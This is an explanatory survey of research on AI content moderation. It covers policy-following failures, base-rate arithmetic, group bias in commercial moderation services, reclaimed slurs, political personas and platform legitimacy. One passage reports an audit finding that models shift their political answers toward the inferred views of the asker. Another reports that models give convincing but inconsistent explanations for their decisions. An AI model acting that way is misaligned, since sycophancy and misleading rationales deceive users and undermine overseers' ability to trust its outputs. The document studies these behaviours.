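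The researchers took texts from four public datasets. To get a correct answer for each text under each rule, they had GPT-4.1 score every text from 0 to 10 on six features, without seeing the rules, and then converted the scores into answers with fixed formulas. For example, a text broke the intent rule if it scored above 3 for both harmful subject and approval, and its approval score was more than 2 points above its neutrality score. Five people then labelled 200 of the texts. Their majority view matched the formulas for 82% of the answers on wording, 84% on intent and 98% on instructions.

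Under the datasets' original labels, which combine many kinds of harm, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 92% to 99% of the harmful texts. Under the intent rule alone, it caught only 25% of the violations in Civil Comments, a collection of public comments, and GPT-5.2 caught 33%. Under the wording rule, all four models flagged too much, including jokes and quotations. They would probably misjudge a text like the leftovers post.

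The most revealing results come from texts that broke either the intent rule or the instructions rule but not both. A model that gives the same answer under both rules must get one wrong, and a model that guesses at random gets both right a quarter of the time. On Civil Comments, the four models got both right for 25% to 31% of these texts. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, they got both right for only 6% to 17%, which is worse than guessing. The best result on any dataset was 53%, by GPT-5.2.

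These numbers depend on answers that came partly from another model, and the human labellers agreed on intent only about 71% of the time. The study tested general-purpose models, none of them among the newest, rather than models trained to apply a supplied policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. But disputed labels are unlikely to explain results as low as 6%, especially since people agreed so closely with the formula for instructions. Platforms shouldn't assume that a model will apply a rule as narrowly as it is written.

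Zhang and colleagues suggest building the rule into the procedure, not just the prompt. A platform could ask the model simple questions, such as whether a post contains steps someone could follow, and have ordinary software combine the answers. This would make it clearer which answer led to a removal, but the platform would have to turn its policy into precise conditions.

### One million posts

Gemini missed three-quarters of the intent violations in Civil Comments but was still 92% accurate, because most comments didn't break the rule and it usually judged those correctly. Rare violations cause a second problem, even for a model that catches nearly all of them.

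Suppose that users write one million posts and 1% of them, or 10,000, break the rules. The moderation model has a false negative rate of 10%, so it catches 9,000 violations and misses 1,000. Its false positive rate is only 2%, but that applies to 990,000 harmless posts, so it wrongly flags 19,800. It flags 28,800 posts in total, and only 9,000 of those flags, about 31%, are right. In general, if p is the share of posts that break the rules,

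share of flags that are right = p(1 − FNR) / (p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR)

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. The share p is called the base rate, and it can matter as much as the quality of the model. If only 0.1% of posts broke the rules, the same model would be right in about 4% of its flags.

A higher threshold helps some models more than others. The second row of this table uses a hypothetical threshold that lowers the false positive rate to 0.2% and raises the false negative rate to 30%.

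| Threshold | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 9,000 | 1,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| Higher | 7,000 | 3,000 | 1,980 | 78% |

The lower threshold is unsuitable for automatic removal because more than two-thirds of the removed posts would be harmless. It could work well for choosing which posts to send to moderators, if the platform has enough moderators to read 28,800 posts. The higher threshold suits automatic removal better, but it leaves three times as many violations online. The table can't show whether the mistakes affect some groups of users more than others.

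A second check can improve on both rows. Suppose the platform keeps the lower threshold and sends the 28,800 flagged posts to a slower reasoning model that classifies 95% of the violations and 95% of the harmless posts correctly. It would confirm 8,550 violations and wrongly confirm 990 harmless posts, so about 90% of the removals would be right. The platform would run the slower model on less than 3% of all posts, which is why OpenAI uses two stages. The calculation assumes that the two models' mistakes are independent. If both models misclassify jokes about killing a brother as threats, the second will confirm many of the first one's mistakes.

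## Whose posts are wrongly removed and whose are wrongly left up

A platform can know its overall false positive rate without knowing whose posts are wrongly flagged most often. Suppose a moderation model wrongly flags 6% of one group's harmless posts and 2% of everyone else's. If that group writes one in 20 of the platform's harmless posts, the overall rate is 2.2%, close to the 2% for everyone else.

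Bias in moderation means a difference in error rates between groups. A model is unbiased in this sense if

P(flagged | harmless, group A) = P(flagged | harmless, group B)

and if it also misses the same share of violations for each group. The formula compares harmless posts only with other harmless posts, so a group's rate doesn't rise just because the group receives more abuse. Using one threshold for everyone doesn't guarantee equal rates. If a model gives harmless posts about one group slightly higher scores, more of them will exceed the threshold.

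Moderation errors can be compared by who writes the posts or by whom the posts are about. The largest audits compare errors by whom the posts are about, because their test data seldom records who wrote a text. The two groups overlap because people often write about their own lives, but journalists and neighbours also write harmless posts about Muslims, for example.

### Five commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective API, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. They ran the tests between March and August 2024 on English texts from four datasets already labelled for hate speech. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit hate. ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contain a lot of implicit hate,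 which attacks a group through stereotypes or insinuation, often without slurs. The table gives the results for one dataset of each kind.

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | SBIC: harmless texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
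| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed a larger share of the hate in SBIC. On ToxiGen, which consists largely of machine-written text, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. It scored a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts. Its good results on Civil Comments may overstate its accuracy, because Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also published that dataset.

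Accuracy sometimes differed sharply between groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although only 200 of them were hateful. Microsoft's service scored 49% for ToxiGen texts about LGBTQ people on a ranking measure where 50% is no better than guessing. The services were generally most accurate on texts about women, and they often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latin American people.

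To test whether identity words themselves raised the scores, the researchers built about 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in such a word, for example "gay" in one and its majority counterpart in the other. Most minority words raised the score. "Gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for LGBTQ terms as a whole. Words for Latin Americans tended to lower it. Scores from OpenAI's service changed least when the words were swapped.

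Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 wrongful flags and 1,086 misses, using software that estimated how much each word had contributed to the score. Words such as "gay" and "jews" had raised the scores of harmless texts above the threshold, while pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" had kept hateful texts below it. Neutral statements that named a group made up 27% of the reasons recorded for Microsoft's wrongful flags but 6% for Perspective's. All five services also flagged counter-speech, meaning posts that answer or condemn hate. Some of the apparent mistakes came from the datasets' labels. The two researchers judged that 13% of Perspective's supposedly wrongful flags were on texts that were in fact hateful.

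Moderation services make both kinds of error because they rely on identity words. A service that has learned to associate "Jewish" with hate may flag a post about a Jewish holiday and miss an insult that never names its target. These error rates are out of date for at least one service, since OpenAI's current moderation model dates from September 2024, just after the tests ended.

### Stories about nine groups

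Because chatbot developers use similar filters on what their models write, a biased filter can block a story as well as a comment. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested this with about 568,000 texts, including summaries of films and television episodes. They counted a summary as harmless if the film was rated PG-13 or milder, or the episode had an equivalent rating. Their five systems were Perspective, the OpenAI and Google services, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. For systems that return a yes-or-no flag, they calculated

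speech suppression = false positive rate for texts about the group / false positive rate for all texts

A value of 1 means that the group's rate equals the overall rate. In the example of two equally sized groups with rates of 2% and 6%, the overall rate is 4%, so the values are 0.5 and 1.5. For systems that return only scores, the researchers instead compared median scores on harmless texts.

Every system did badly on texts about religions other than Christianity. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged short online comments about these religions at 2.19 times its overall rate. Among the longer texts, which were mostly film and television summaries, Llama Guard wrongly flagged those about these religions at 2.35 times its overall rate. But some of the worst results were for majority groups. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged the longer texts about men at five times its overall rate, and Claude wrongly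 flagged about a quarter of them. These ratios can't separate the effect of mentioning a group from the effect of the subjects that tend to appear alongside it. Most of the wrongful flags on these texts involved violence such as shootings, so the result for men probably has more to do with action films than with prejudice against men.

Template sentences that differ only in the identity word come closer to isolating that word's effect. OpenAI had trained its model on such sentences, which removed the association between the word and harmful content for most groups, and the model almost never wrongly flagged sentences about them. But its false positive rate was still 3.59 times the overall rate for sentences about LGBT people and 1.83 times the overall rate for sentences about straight people.

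The systems also flagged texts about different groups for different reasons. They were more likely to classify harmless texts about disability as self-harm, texts about sexual orientation (gay or straight) as sexual content, and texts about non-Christian religions as hate. A platform that monitors only its total error rate would miss these patterns, which indicate where to start looking for the fault.

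### Three reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are hard to moderate because the same word can be an attack or a greeting. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (the slur against gay men) and the b-word (the insult against women). Twenty-one people from the targeted communities each judged the posts for one slur. They said whether the use was reclaimed and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post, first assuming the author belonged to the group and then assuming the author didn't.

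Chance and Chang later used the same posts to audit eight language models. Four were built for moderation (OpenAI's service, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma) and four were general-purpose (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat). They took the annotators' majority view of whether a slur was reclaimed as the correct answer and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

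which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table combines the two studies. The annotators' agreement with each other is on a similar scale, called Krippendorff's alpha. The gap for Perspective is the average difference between its score for an identity attack and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported.

| | N-word | F-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
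| Annotators' agreement with each other on whether the slur was reclaimed | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Models' agreement with the majority (κ) | At most 0.04, and negative for nearly all | Low, and negative for some | Highest of the three |
| Perspective's gap if the author belongs to the group | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Perspective's gap if the author is an outsider | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

With all three slurs combined, the models' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, and with the basic prompt no model was more accurate than a program that always answered "reclaimed". WildGuard, a guard model for chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post. Llama Guard 3 flagged most reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word as hate, even though its definition of hate covers only content that demeans or dehumanises people. As a group, models built for moderation did no better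 than general-purpose ones.

Chance and Chang conclude that the models fail most on language reclaimed by Black communities, but the kappas alone are weak evidence for this. On the n-word posts, the annotators agreed no better than chance about what was reclaimed, so the majority answer was close to arbitrary and even an excellent model would have had a kappa near zero. The models' results and the annotators' agreement were also both highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word.

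The comparison with Perspective's scores provides better evidence because it uses the share of annotators who wanted a post reported and doesn't need a single correct answer. Perspective scored every post containing the n-word at 0.40 or higher. These scores were close to the share of Black annotators who wanted the post reported if its author was an outsider, but far from the share who wanted it reported if its author was Black. For the b-word, Perspective's scores were slightly closer to what annotators wanted if the author belonged to the group the word targets. The annotators came from professional networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, so their views may differ from those of most users.

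### Whether definitions change the decisions

Chance and Chang then gave the models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. For ShieldGemma, they added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. They measured the effect with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the reclaimed posts and is usually right when it labels a post reclaimed. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation service also improved, but Llama 3.1 and WildChat got worse.

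ShieldGemma improved mainly by becoming more lenient. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. Since most of the test posts were reclaimed, lowering all the scores corrected more mistakes than it caused. On a platform where most uses of a slur are hostile, the same sentence could cause more mistakes than it corrects.

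The models that explain their decisions repeated words from the definitions whichever way they decided. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the new prompt, became the most characteristic term in their explanations for calling a use of the n-word derogatory. A moderator reading such an explanation might think the model had applied the definition carefully, when it had mostly restated it.

The test has two weaknesses. First, the new prompt for the models that write answers also told them to assume that the author belonged to the group. The annotators had answered under that assumption, but the original prompt didn't mention it, so some of the improvement may have come from this information about the author and not from the definitions. Second, OpenAI's moderation service normally returns only scores, but Chance and Chang obtained written answers from it through what they call an "integrated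 configuration". Those answers may reflect GPT-4o more than the service that platforms use.

Chance and Chang list Llama Guard 3 among the systems that can't be steered, but Meta's researchers trained the original Llama Guard to follow an edited list of categories. Nobody has shown that an edited list would fail here. The audit's general-purpose models are also old, and newer ones may use definitions better.

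### Causes of unequal errors

The training data makes some words look more hateful than they are. Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minorities in the HateXplain dataset were labelled hateful. A model trained on such data can score well by flagging those words and ignoring the rest of the sentence. Hartmann and colleagues also cite an older dataset in which a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and a single author wrote 90% of the racist ones. A model trained on those tweets could learn to treat one person's writing habits as signs of hate.

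Swearing misleads models in a similar way. *Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues, March 2026) tested Perspective, Llama Guard 3 and four general-purpose models by hiding swear words in some texts and adding them to others. Hiding the swearing in harmless texts stopped the models from flagging most of them. Adding an untargeted swear word to the end of a clean, harmless text sharply reduced accuracy, often more so in the larger models. Llama Guard 3 performed best, but it still flagged reclaimed slurs in Chance and Chang's audit, so a model that can tell swearing from hate may not be able to tell a reclaimed slur from a hateful one.

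The choice of annotators is another cause of these errors. People outside a group may not recognise its jokes, quotations and slang, and a model trained on their labels learns their mistakes. But annotators from within the group can disagree too. In the study by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, one annotator read a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé and another thought it was nonsense, so they gave it opposite labels.

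Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure?*, looked for signs of whose judgements models had learned. They ran 11 models on SBIC and CREHate, two datasets that record each annotator's gender and ethnicity, and compared each model's probabilities with individual labels using the Brier score, an average squared error. If a model gives a text a 70% chance of being hateful, its score is 0.09 against an annotator who labels the text hateful and 0.49 against one who labels it harmless. When one person's label differs from the majority's, subtracting the score for the majority's label from the score for that person's label shows which label the model's probability is closer to. They then measured how far the pattern of these differences in each demographic group departed from the pattern for all annotators.

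The study concludes that most models are least certain about labels from non-white annotators, and that F1 scores don't show this. The SBIC results support this conclusion. In CREHate, however, non-white men differed least from the overall pattern on ten of the 11 models, and only non-white women tended to stand out. The differences were small in both datasets. A group that supplied few of the labels will also tend to differ more from the total than one that supplied most of them. The study is therefore stronger evidence that accuracy and confidence can diverge than that models favor the labels of white annotators.

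Models can miss hate when their training data contains few examples of it. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that there is too little hate against disabled, Asian and Latin American people in training data for models to recognise it reliably. Texts that attack several groups at once are even rarer. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, combined 12 English datasets and found that only about 12% of the biased texts had more than one kind of target, such as both race and gender. The models they tested were consistently weaker on those texts. A system that detects racism and sexism fairly well when they occur separately could therefore miss an insult aimed specifically at Black women.

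### Languages other than English

Most of this evidence is about English. Hartmann and colleagues tested only English, but they cite earlier work on languages including Hindi and Arabic, which often found that moderation models performed worse than in English. Ye and colleagues found the same reliance on swearing in a smaller check of texts in several languages. Neither result measures how often speakers of a particular language have posts wrongly removed.

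Nineteen teams took part in a 2026 competition to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian, Spanish and English tweets about LGBTQ people (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026, *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*). Reclaimed uses made up 207 of the 1,086 Italian tweets the organisers supplied and 133 of the 876 Spanish ones. One entry, *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), lists the shortage of reclaimed examples as a main obstacle, along with differences in how speakers of each language reclaim slurs. A model that recognises sarcasm in English may miss the equivalent cues in Italian.

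Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, reached an F1 of 0.85 in Italian and 0.70 in Spanish. They attribute the gap mainly to their starting models, since the Italian one had already been trained to detect hate speech, while the Spanish one was a general multilingual model. Spanish has far more speakers than Italian, so having many users doesn't guarantee good moderation in a language. Someone also has to collect suitable examples and train a model on them.

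### Who is speaking

Defenders of automated moderation can object that some of these errors are unavoidable, because a text doesn't always show who wrote it. Suppose that 1,000 users post the same sentence containing a slur, 600 of them as a greeting within the targeted group and 400 as an insult from outside it. A system that reads only the text has to treat all the posts alike, so whatever its threshold or definition, it will either remove the 600 greetings or leave up the 400 insults. The annotators' answers support this objection, since whether they wanted a post reported often depended on who they were told to imagine as its author.

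But the objection doesn't explain why the errors fall so unevenly. A system that can't identify the speaker still has to rely on some assumption about who is speaking. Perspective's scores fitted an outsider's use of the n-word better than an insider's, while its scores for the b-word fitted an insider's use slightly better. The first assumption harms Black users when they write to each other. It might be defensible if outsiders wrote most posts containing the n-word, but the study didn't measure that, and the proportion could vary between platforms.

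Many errors also have nothing to do with who is speaking. When Hartmann and colleagues classified the services' wrongful flags, reclaimed language made up at most 10% of the recorded reasons for any service. Including all other wrongly flagged slurs brought the share to between 5% and 23%. Neutral statements about a group and posts condemning hate are harmless whoever writes them. Perspective gave a high identity-attack score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once because the British slang for cigarettes is the same as a slur, even though the rest of the sentence made the meaning obvious.

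Besides a post's text, a platform usually has the thread, the account's history and the user's profile. Tedeschini and Fasulo used profile descriptions, which the competition supplied for one of its two tasks. They had a language model guess from each tweet and profile whether the writer was affiliated with the LGBTQ community, and trained part of their system on the guesses. The system did no better than a simpler model that read the same tweet and profile. Both had the profile, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the profile helped.

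Guessing users' sexual orientation could also harm the people it is meant to protect, especially if the guesses leaked or a government demanded them. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the privacy and stereotyping risks, and used the guesses only in training. Sometimes the guess isn't necessary. In one of the Spanish tweets, the writer said they had woken up more of a "marica", a slur for a gay man, than on any other day. The profile gave only a profession and a place, but the cheerful first-person wording made it clear that the writer had reclaimed the word.

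## Why moderation models disagree, and whether they lean politically

Two moderation models often judge the same post differently, even though both have equally little information about its author. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) measured these differences by sending more than 1.3 million artificial sentences to seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, four general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective API.

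### The same sentence in seven systems

The researchers built each hateful sentence by combining "all" or "some", the name of one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, a call to exclude or harm the group. The groups included races, religions, social classes, ideologies and interest groups such as animal rights activists. Some of the names were slurs. Two openings, 54 phrases and 71 endings (one of them blank) make 7,668 sentences for each group and 958,500 altogether. (The paper mentions 55 phrases, but its totals fit 54.) The remaining sentences were positive or neutral.

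Each system scored the sentences from 0 to 1. The average for hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The table gives the averages for two of the groups on six of the systems.

| System | Attacks on "woke people" | Attacks on Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
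| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's service is last in the first column and second in the other, so the systems differ in more than strictness. Differences in strictness alone would leave them in the same order in both columns.

Protection was least consistent for groups defined by education, interests or class (the standard deviation of scores was about 0.3) and most consistent for sexual orientation (0.19), gender (0.22) and race (0.23). Some of this spread comes from differences between phrases and between groups in the same category, rather than from disagreement between systems. Attacks on interest groups scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.82 for attacks based on sexual orientation. This gap isn't necessarily a mistake, since a platform may well want to protect gay people more strongly than animal rights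 activists.

The seven scores don't all measure the same thing. A moderation service reports its confidence that a text breaks a rule, whereas the general-purpose models rated each sentence on a numerical scale. A gap of 0.5 between two systems therefore doesn't mean they would disagree about half of all posts. The study also has no human judgements to compare the scores with. The researchers are now collecting them, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

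### Different thresholds and different readings

Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that Mistral's service flags texts scoring above 0.629 and OpenAI's flags them from about 0.40. If both gave a post 0.5, only OpenAI's would flag it. A platform can remove this kind of difference by ignoring the flags and applying its own threshold to the scores.

The general-purpose models did not use a single score threshold for hate speech. Mistral Large began labeling sentences about Christians as hate speech at a score of about 0.4, but labeled sentences containing slurs against Black people as hate speech only above 0.6. Claude and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence containing the most severe of those slurs, whatever score they had given it.

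The systems sometimes disagree about what counts as hate, and changing a score threshold can't resolve that. Another test used sentences saying that all members of a group, named by a slur, were great people. When the slur was against Black people, Claude's average scores were between 0.855 and 0.998, and those of OpenAI's service were between 0.018 and 0.142. Claude apparently treated the slur as harmful in itself, while OpenAI's service gave more weight to the rest of the sentence. Similarly, Mistral's service scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored them 0.03. Mistral's result is better for a platform that forbids praise of hate groups, and OpenAI's for one that forbids only attacks.

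Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, so each applied its own. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested whether a definition helps. They gave four newer models 421 sentence templates from the published test HateCheck and changed only the group each sentence was about. All four models scored above 95% overall. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about six other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but the version about women as personal dislike.

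Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but changes this small could be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and Hy4 gave that as its reason for no longer flagging 13 attacks on them that it had caught before. The four models, all from Chinese developers, varied a lot. MiniMax M3.1 Flash gave different verdicts for different groups on under 1% of the hateful templates, compared with 10.5% for Hy4.

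### Models with a political persona

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested whether giving a model a political viewpoint changes its moderation decisions. They used 200,000 short descriptions of invented people and had six open models answer the Political Compass Test as each person. The test has 62 statements and places people on two scales, from economic left to right and from socially libertarian to authoritarian. For each model, the researchers chose 400 personas with extreme results, 100 from each corner of the compass, and had the model judge the same posts in the role of each persona. They also made a second selection of 200 personas from the far economic left and 200 from the far economic right.

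Personas barely changed accuracy for most of the models. On 10,000 posts, the three text models scored 0.3 to 1.3 points higher with personas than without. On hateful memes, two of the three models that handle images lost about a point or less, but the third, a small model, fell from 63.8% to 57.3%.

The personas changed which posts the models flagged. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 36.7% of the posts with libertarian-left personas and 31.5% with authoritarian-right ones. The libertarian-left personas caught more of the hateful posts, but a slightly larger share of their flags was wrong. Personas from the same corner of the political compass also agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.88) than with personas from other corners (0.84). On 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, agreement fell to 0.58 within corners and 0.41 between them. The gap was smaller in the 8-billion-parameter version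 of Llama.

On the political posts, Llama 3.1 70B was better at recognising hate against the persona's own side:

| Target of the post | Flagged by left-wing personas | Flagged by right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |

Qwen2.5 32B showed the same reversal, while the smaller Llama flagged more posts of every kind when given a left-wing persona. Every post in this set was labelled hateful, so the results can't show whether a model with a partisan persona would also flag fair criticism of its own side.

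In the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), Gianluca Demartini, one of the researchers, says the study shows a risk that language models "will lean towards certain perspectives". The experiment shows only that instructions can make a model partisan, which matters if an operator writes a slanted system prompt. It does not show that models are partisan without such instructions. Some models also resist them better than others. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, found that heavily safety-trained models were less affected by political personas than "uncensored" ones, and more accurate at detecting hate speech (69.0% compared with 64.1%).

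### Evidence of a lean without a persona

Most evidence of a default political lean comes from models' answers to political questions. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived the answers as left-leaning. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites research that found that models are closer to Democrats than to Republicans and that training data contains more left-leaning than right-leaning text.

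The size of the lean, however, is hard to measure. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages and hundreds of variations. Most scored as left-wing and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted the results. The smallest model looked centrist mainly because its answers hardly depended on the questions. Models may also adapt to the person asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), all six models moved to the right when told the asker was a conservative Republican. They also moved to the left when told the asker was a progressive, but by much less.

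A model that leans politically in conversation may not show the same lean in moderation. When Debevc and colleagues tested models on detecting hate speech, political personas mattered less than the model's size and the group under attack. Without personas, the models were best at recognising hate against LGBTQ people and Christians, and worst at recognising hate against women, Black people, Muslims and white people. That order doesn't fit a simple partisan bias, though the examples for some groups may have been harder to classify. The test did not include attacks on political groups, where Civelli and colleagues found the largest effects.

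### Who is being silenced?

Some conservatives believe that automated moderation treats their opinions as hate. In March 2026 the author Wynton Hall said that Google's Gemini had named only Republicans when asked to find senators whose statements broke its content policies, according to Political Bytes' *Google Gemini Flags Only Republican Senators for Hate Speech Policy Violations* (2026). This is weak evidence, because the result could come from bias in the model or from differences in what the senators said. A better test would give the model the same statements with the speaker's party changed.

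Counts of removed posts have a similar problem. Suppose two political camps write 1,000 posts each, and 20 posts from the first and 40 from the second break the rules. A model that removes 90% of violations and 1% of harmless posts from each camp will remove about 28 posts from the first and 46 from the second, even though its error rates are the same for both.

None of these studies compared false positive rates on harmless posts by conservatives and liberals, which a proper test of the conservative complaint would require. The scores for "woke people" and Christians are only indirect evidence, because they concern the people a post targets, not the person who wrote it. OpenAI's service did respond much more strongly to attacks on Christians, a group that includes many conservatives, than to attacks on "woke people".

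The complaint that moderation silences minorities has more direct support, because audits have measured wrongful flags on identity terms and reclaimed slurs. Wang and Song's results narrow this complaint somewhat. Most of the differences in false positives between groups disappeared when the test sentences were identical, although the models' failure to recognise hate against women remained. Reclaimed slurs, which the test includes only for some groups, had caused much of the difference in false positives.

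Both complaints could be true of the same platform, because they concern different posts. Error rates are also measured against the platform's own rules. If a platform forbids users to call trans women men, a model could enforce that rule perfectly and some conservatives would still feel silenced. Testing the model can't settle their objection to the policy itself.

### Legitimacy as well as accuracy

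Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that accuracy is the wrong main standard for moderation because it assumes that every case has a right answer. Easy cases, such as obvious spam, do have right answers, and platforms should decide them accurately, quickly and openly. In hard cases, reasonable people disagree. An American may read "Cheesehead" as a fond name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may see it as a wartime insult. Even US Supreme Court justices dissented in 26 of the 43 free speech cases the court decided over 20 years.

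Huang proposes judging hard cases by legitimacy, meaning whether users have grounds to accept the platform's power over their speech. Platforms have no constitutional or democratic mandate for this power, so they have to earn acceptance by giving good reasons and letting users comment and appeal. Huang also wants the system as a whole to be consistent and to distribute its errors fairly. Under this proposal, language models would mainly identify hard cases for people to decide, supply context, and explain the decisions to users.

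One objection is that a model can give a plausible reason for one decision without applying it to the next. "Personal dislike" sounds like a fair reason for leaving up a remark about women, but Hy4 called the same remark about trans people hate speech. A user sees only one of these explanations, and a convincing one might discourage an appeal that would have succeeded. Huang acknowledges that models' explanations can mislead, and suggests audits and a right to contest them, but also sees it as an advantage that they can leave users "generally satisfied". Satisfaction is a poor test because a false reason can also satisfy users. Huang also proposes having a model write the explanation after a person decides the case, but the model's reason may not be the person's.

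Using a model's confidence to decide which cases a person reviews is risky too. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that the models they tested were so overconfident that the certainty they stated was unreliable. In Wang and Song's test, MiniMax was at least 90% confident in 84% of its mistakes, although GLM-5.3-Flash's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. With a model like MiniMax, many hard cases would look easy and never reach a person.

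These objections show that a platform can't establish its legitimacy through explanations alone, because checking for consistency still means comparing decisions across groups. They don't weaken the case for appeals to a human moderator, which can work even if the model's explanation is wrong.

### What a vendor's model commits a platform to

A platform that rents a moderation model adopts the vendor's idea of what counts as an attack. Even if the platform can supply its own policy, Wang and Song's results show that a written definition may not override the model's existing tendencies. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) describe AI moderation as "rules by the millions", a vast network of tiny rules that escapes ordinary oversight. Users can read the platform's published policy, but not these rules, which determine what happens to their posts.

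The platform also depends on the vendor's updates. *Watch Your Language* (2023) found that changes to a language model altered its moderation decisions, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine.

Changing vendors also changes the rules, which will soon affect Perspective's remaining customers. A site that moves to Mistral's service and keeps its old threshold will flag many more posts if the service still behaves as it did in Fasching and Lelkes' comparison. Raising the threshold could reduce the number, but the site would flag different posts than before. For example, Perspective gave attacks on "woke people" a higher average score than positive sentences about white nationalists (0.508 compared with 0.263), while Mistral's service scored the positive sentences higher.

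## Ways to correct biased moderation decisions

Changing vendors replaces one set of biases with another. A platform can reduce bias at any stage, from labeling its model's training data to reviewing appeals from users whose posts it removed.

### Labels from the affected group

When outsiders mislabel posts about a group, a model trained on those labels learns their mistakes. A platform can ask members of that group to label the posts instead.

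Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, estimated how much the choice of moderators matters, using judgements by 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Women were more likely than men to want the same comments removed (33% compared with 30%), and Asian respondents were the most likely of any racial group (39%). The researchers then simulated teams of 20 moderators, in which one randomly chosen member decided each comment, and measured how much this reduced the toxicity each group perceived. As men's share of the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

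A team that mirrored the US population still protected some groups less than others. Black users had the smallest reduction in harm of any racial group in all four realistic teams, at 10.6% to 13.5%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users had the same reduction as other users only when they made up about 40% of the team. But the measure counts only the harm left online, so a team that removed everything would get a perfect result. The study therefore can't show whether labels from a group's own members reduce wrongful removals.

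Members of a group also disagree with each other, as the annotators did in Chance and colleagues' study of reclaimed slurs. Taking a majority vote of their labels removes this disagreement from the model's training data.

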